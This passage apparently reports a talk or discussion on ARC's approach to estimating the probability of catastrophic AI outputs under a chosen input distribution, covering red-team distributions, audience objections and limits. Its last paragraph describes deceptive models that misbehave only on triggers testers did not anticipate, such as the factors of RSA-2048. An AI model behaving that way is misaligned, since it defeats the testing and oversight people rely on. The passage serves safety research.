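Even an exact estimate applies only to the distribution D. An audience member asked Hilton why the risk under an ordinary distribution should represent the risk under a hostile one. Hilton replied that adversarial training also depends on someone coming up with plausible situations. An estimator makes this easier because testers don't have to identify the specific dangerous situation, but they must still supply a distribution that includes it.

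ARC suggests adding random noise to the training inputs to broaden the distribution. In the extreme case, D could give every possible input the same probability, so that no failure is left out. But most of those failures would involve gibberish that no user would type. Wu and Hilton add that a very broad distribution requires a demanding definition of catastrophe, so that a harmless model cannot meet it by accident.

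Developers could also use the red team's method as the distribution. If an AI system writes attacks partly at random, they could estimate the chance that it would ever write a successful one, instead of running it a million times. Hilton also suggested that D might contain inputs that nobody can produce, such as all those whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. The estimator would work from a description of these inputs, much as the overseer does in relaxed adversarial training.

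Another audience member objected that real catastrophes would probably involve long interactions rather than one input and one output. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover many steps, including any programs the model runs, and admitted that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

ARC does not think broadening the distribution will catch every deceptive model. A model might misbehave only when it sees something like the factors of RSA-2048, or some future event that it predicted and its testers did not think of. If the distribution D leaves out that input, the estimate can be correct for D and still miss the catastrophe. ARC hopes the estimator can use whatever information the model has about the inputs it will meet. Developers would then have to extract that information from the model, which is the unsolved problem of informed oversight.
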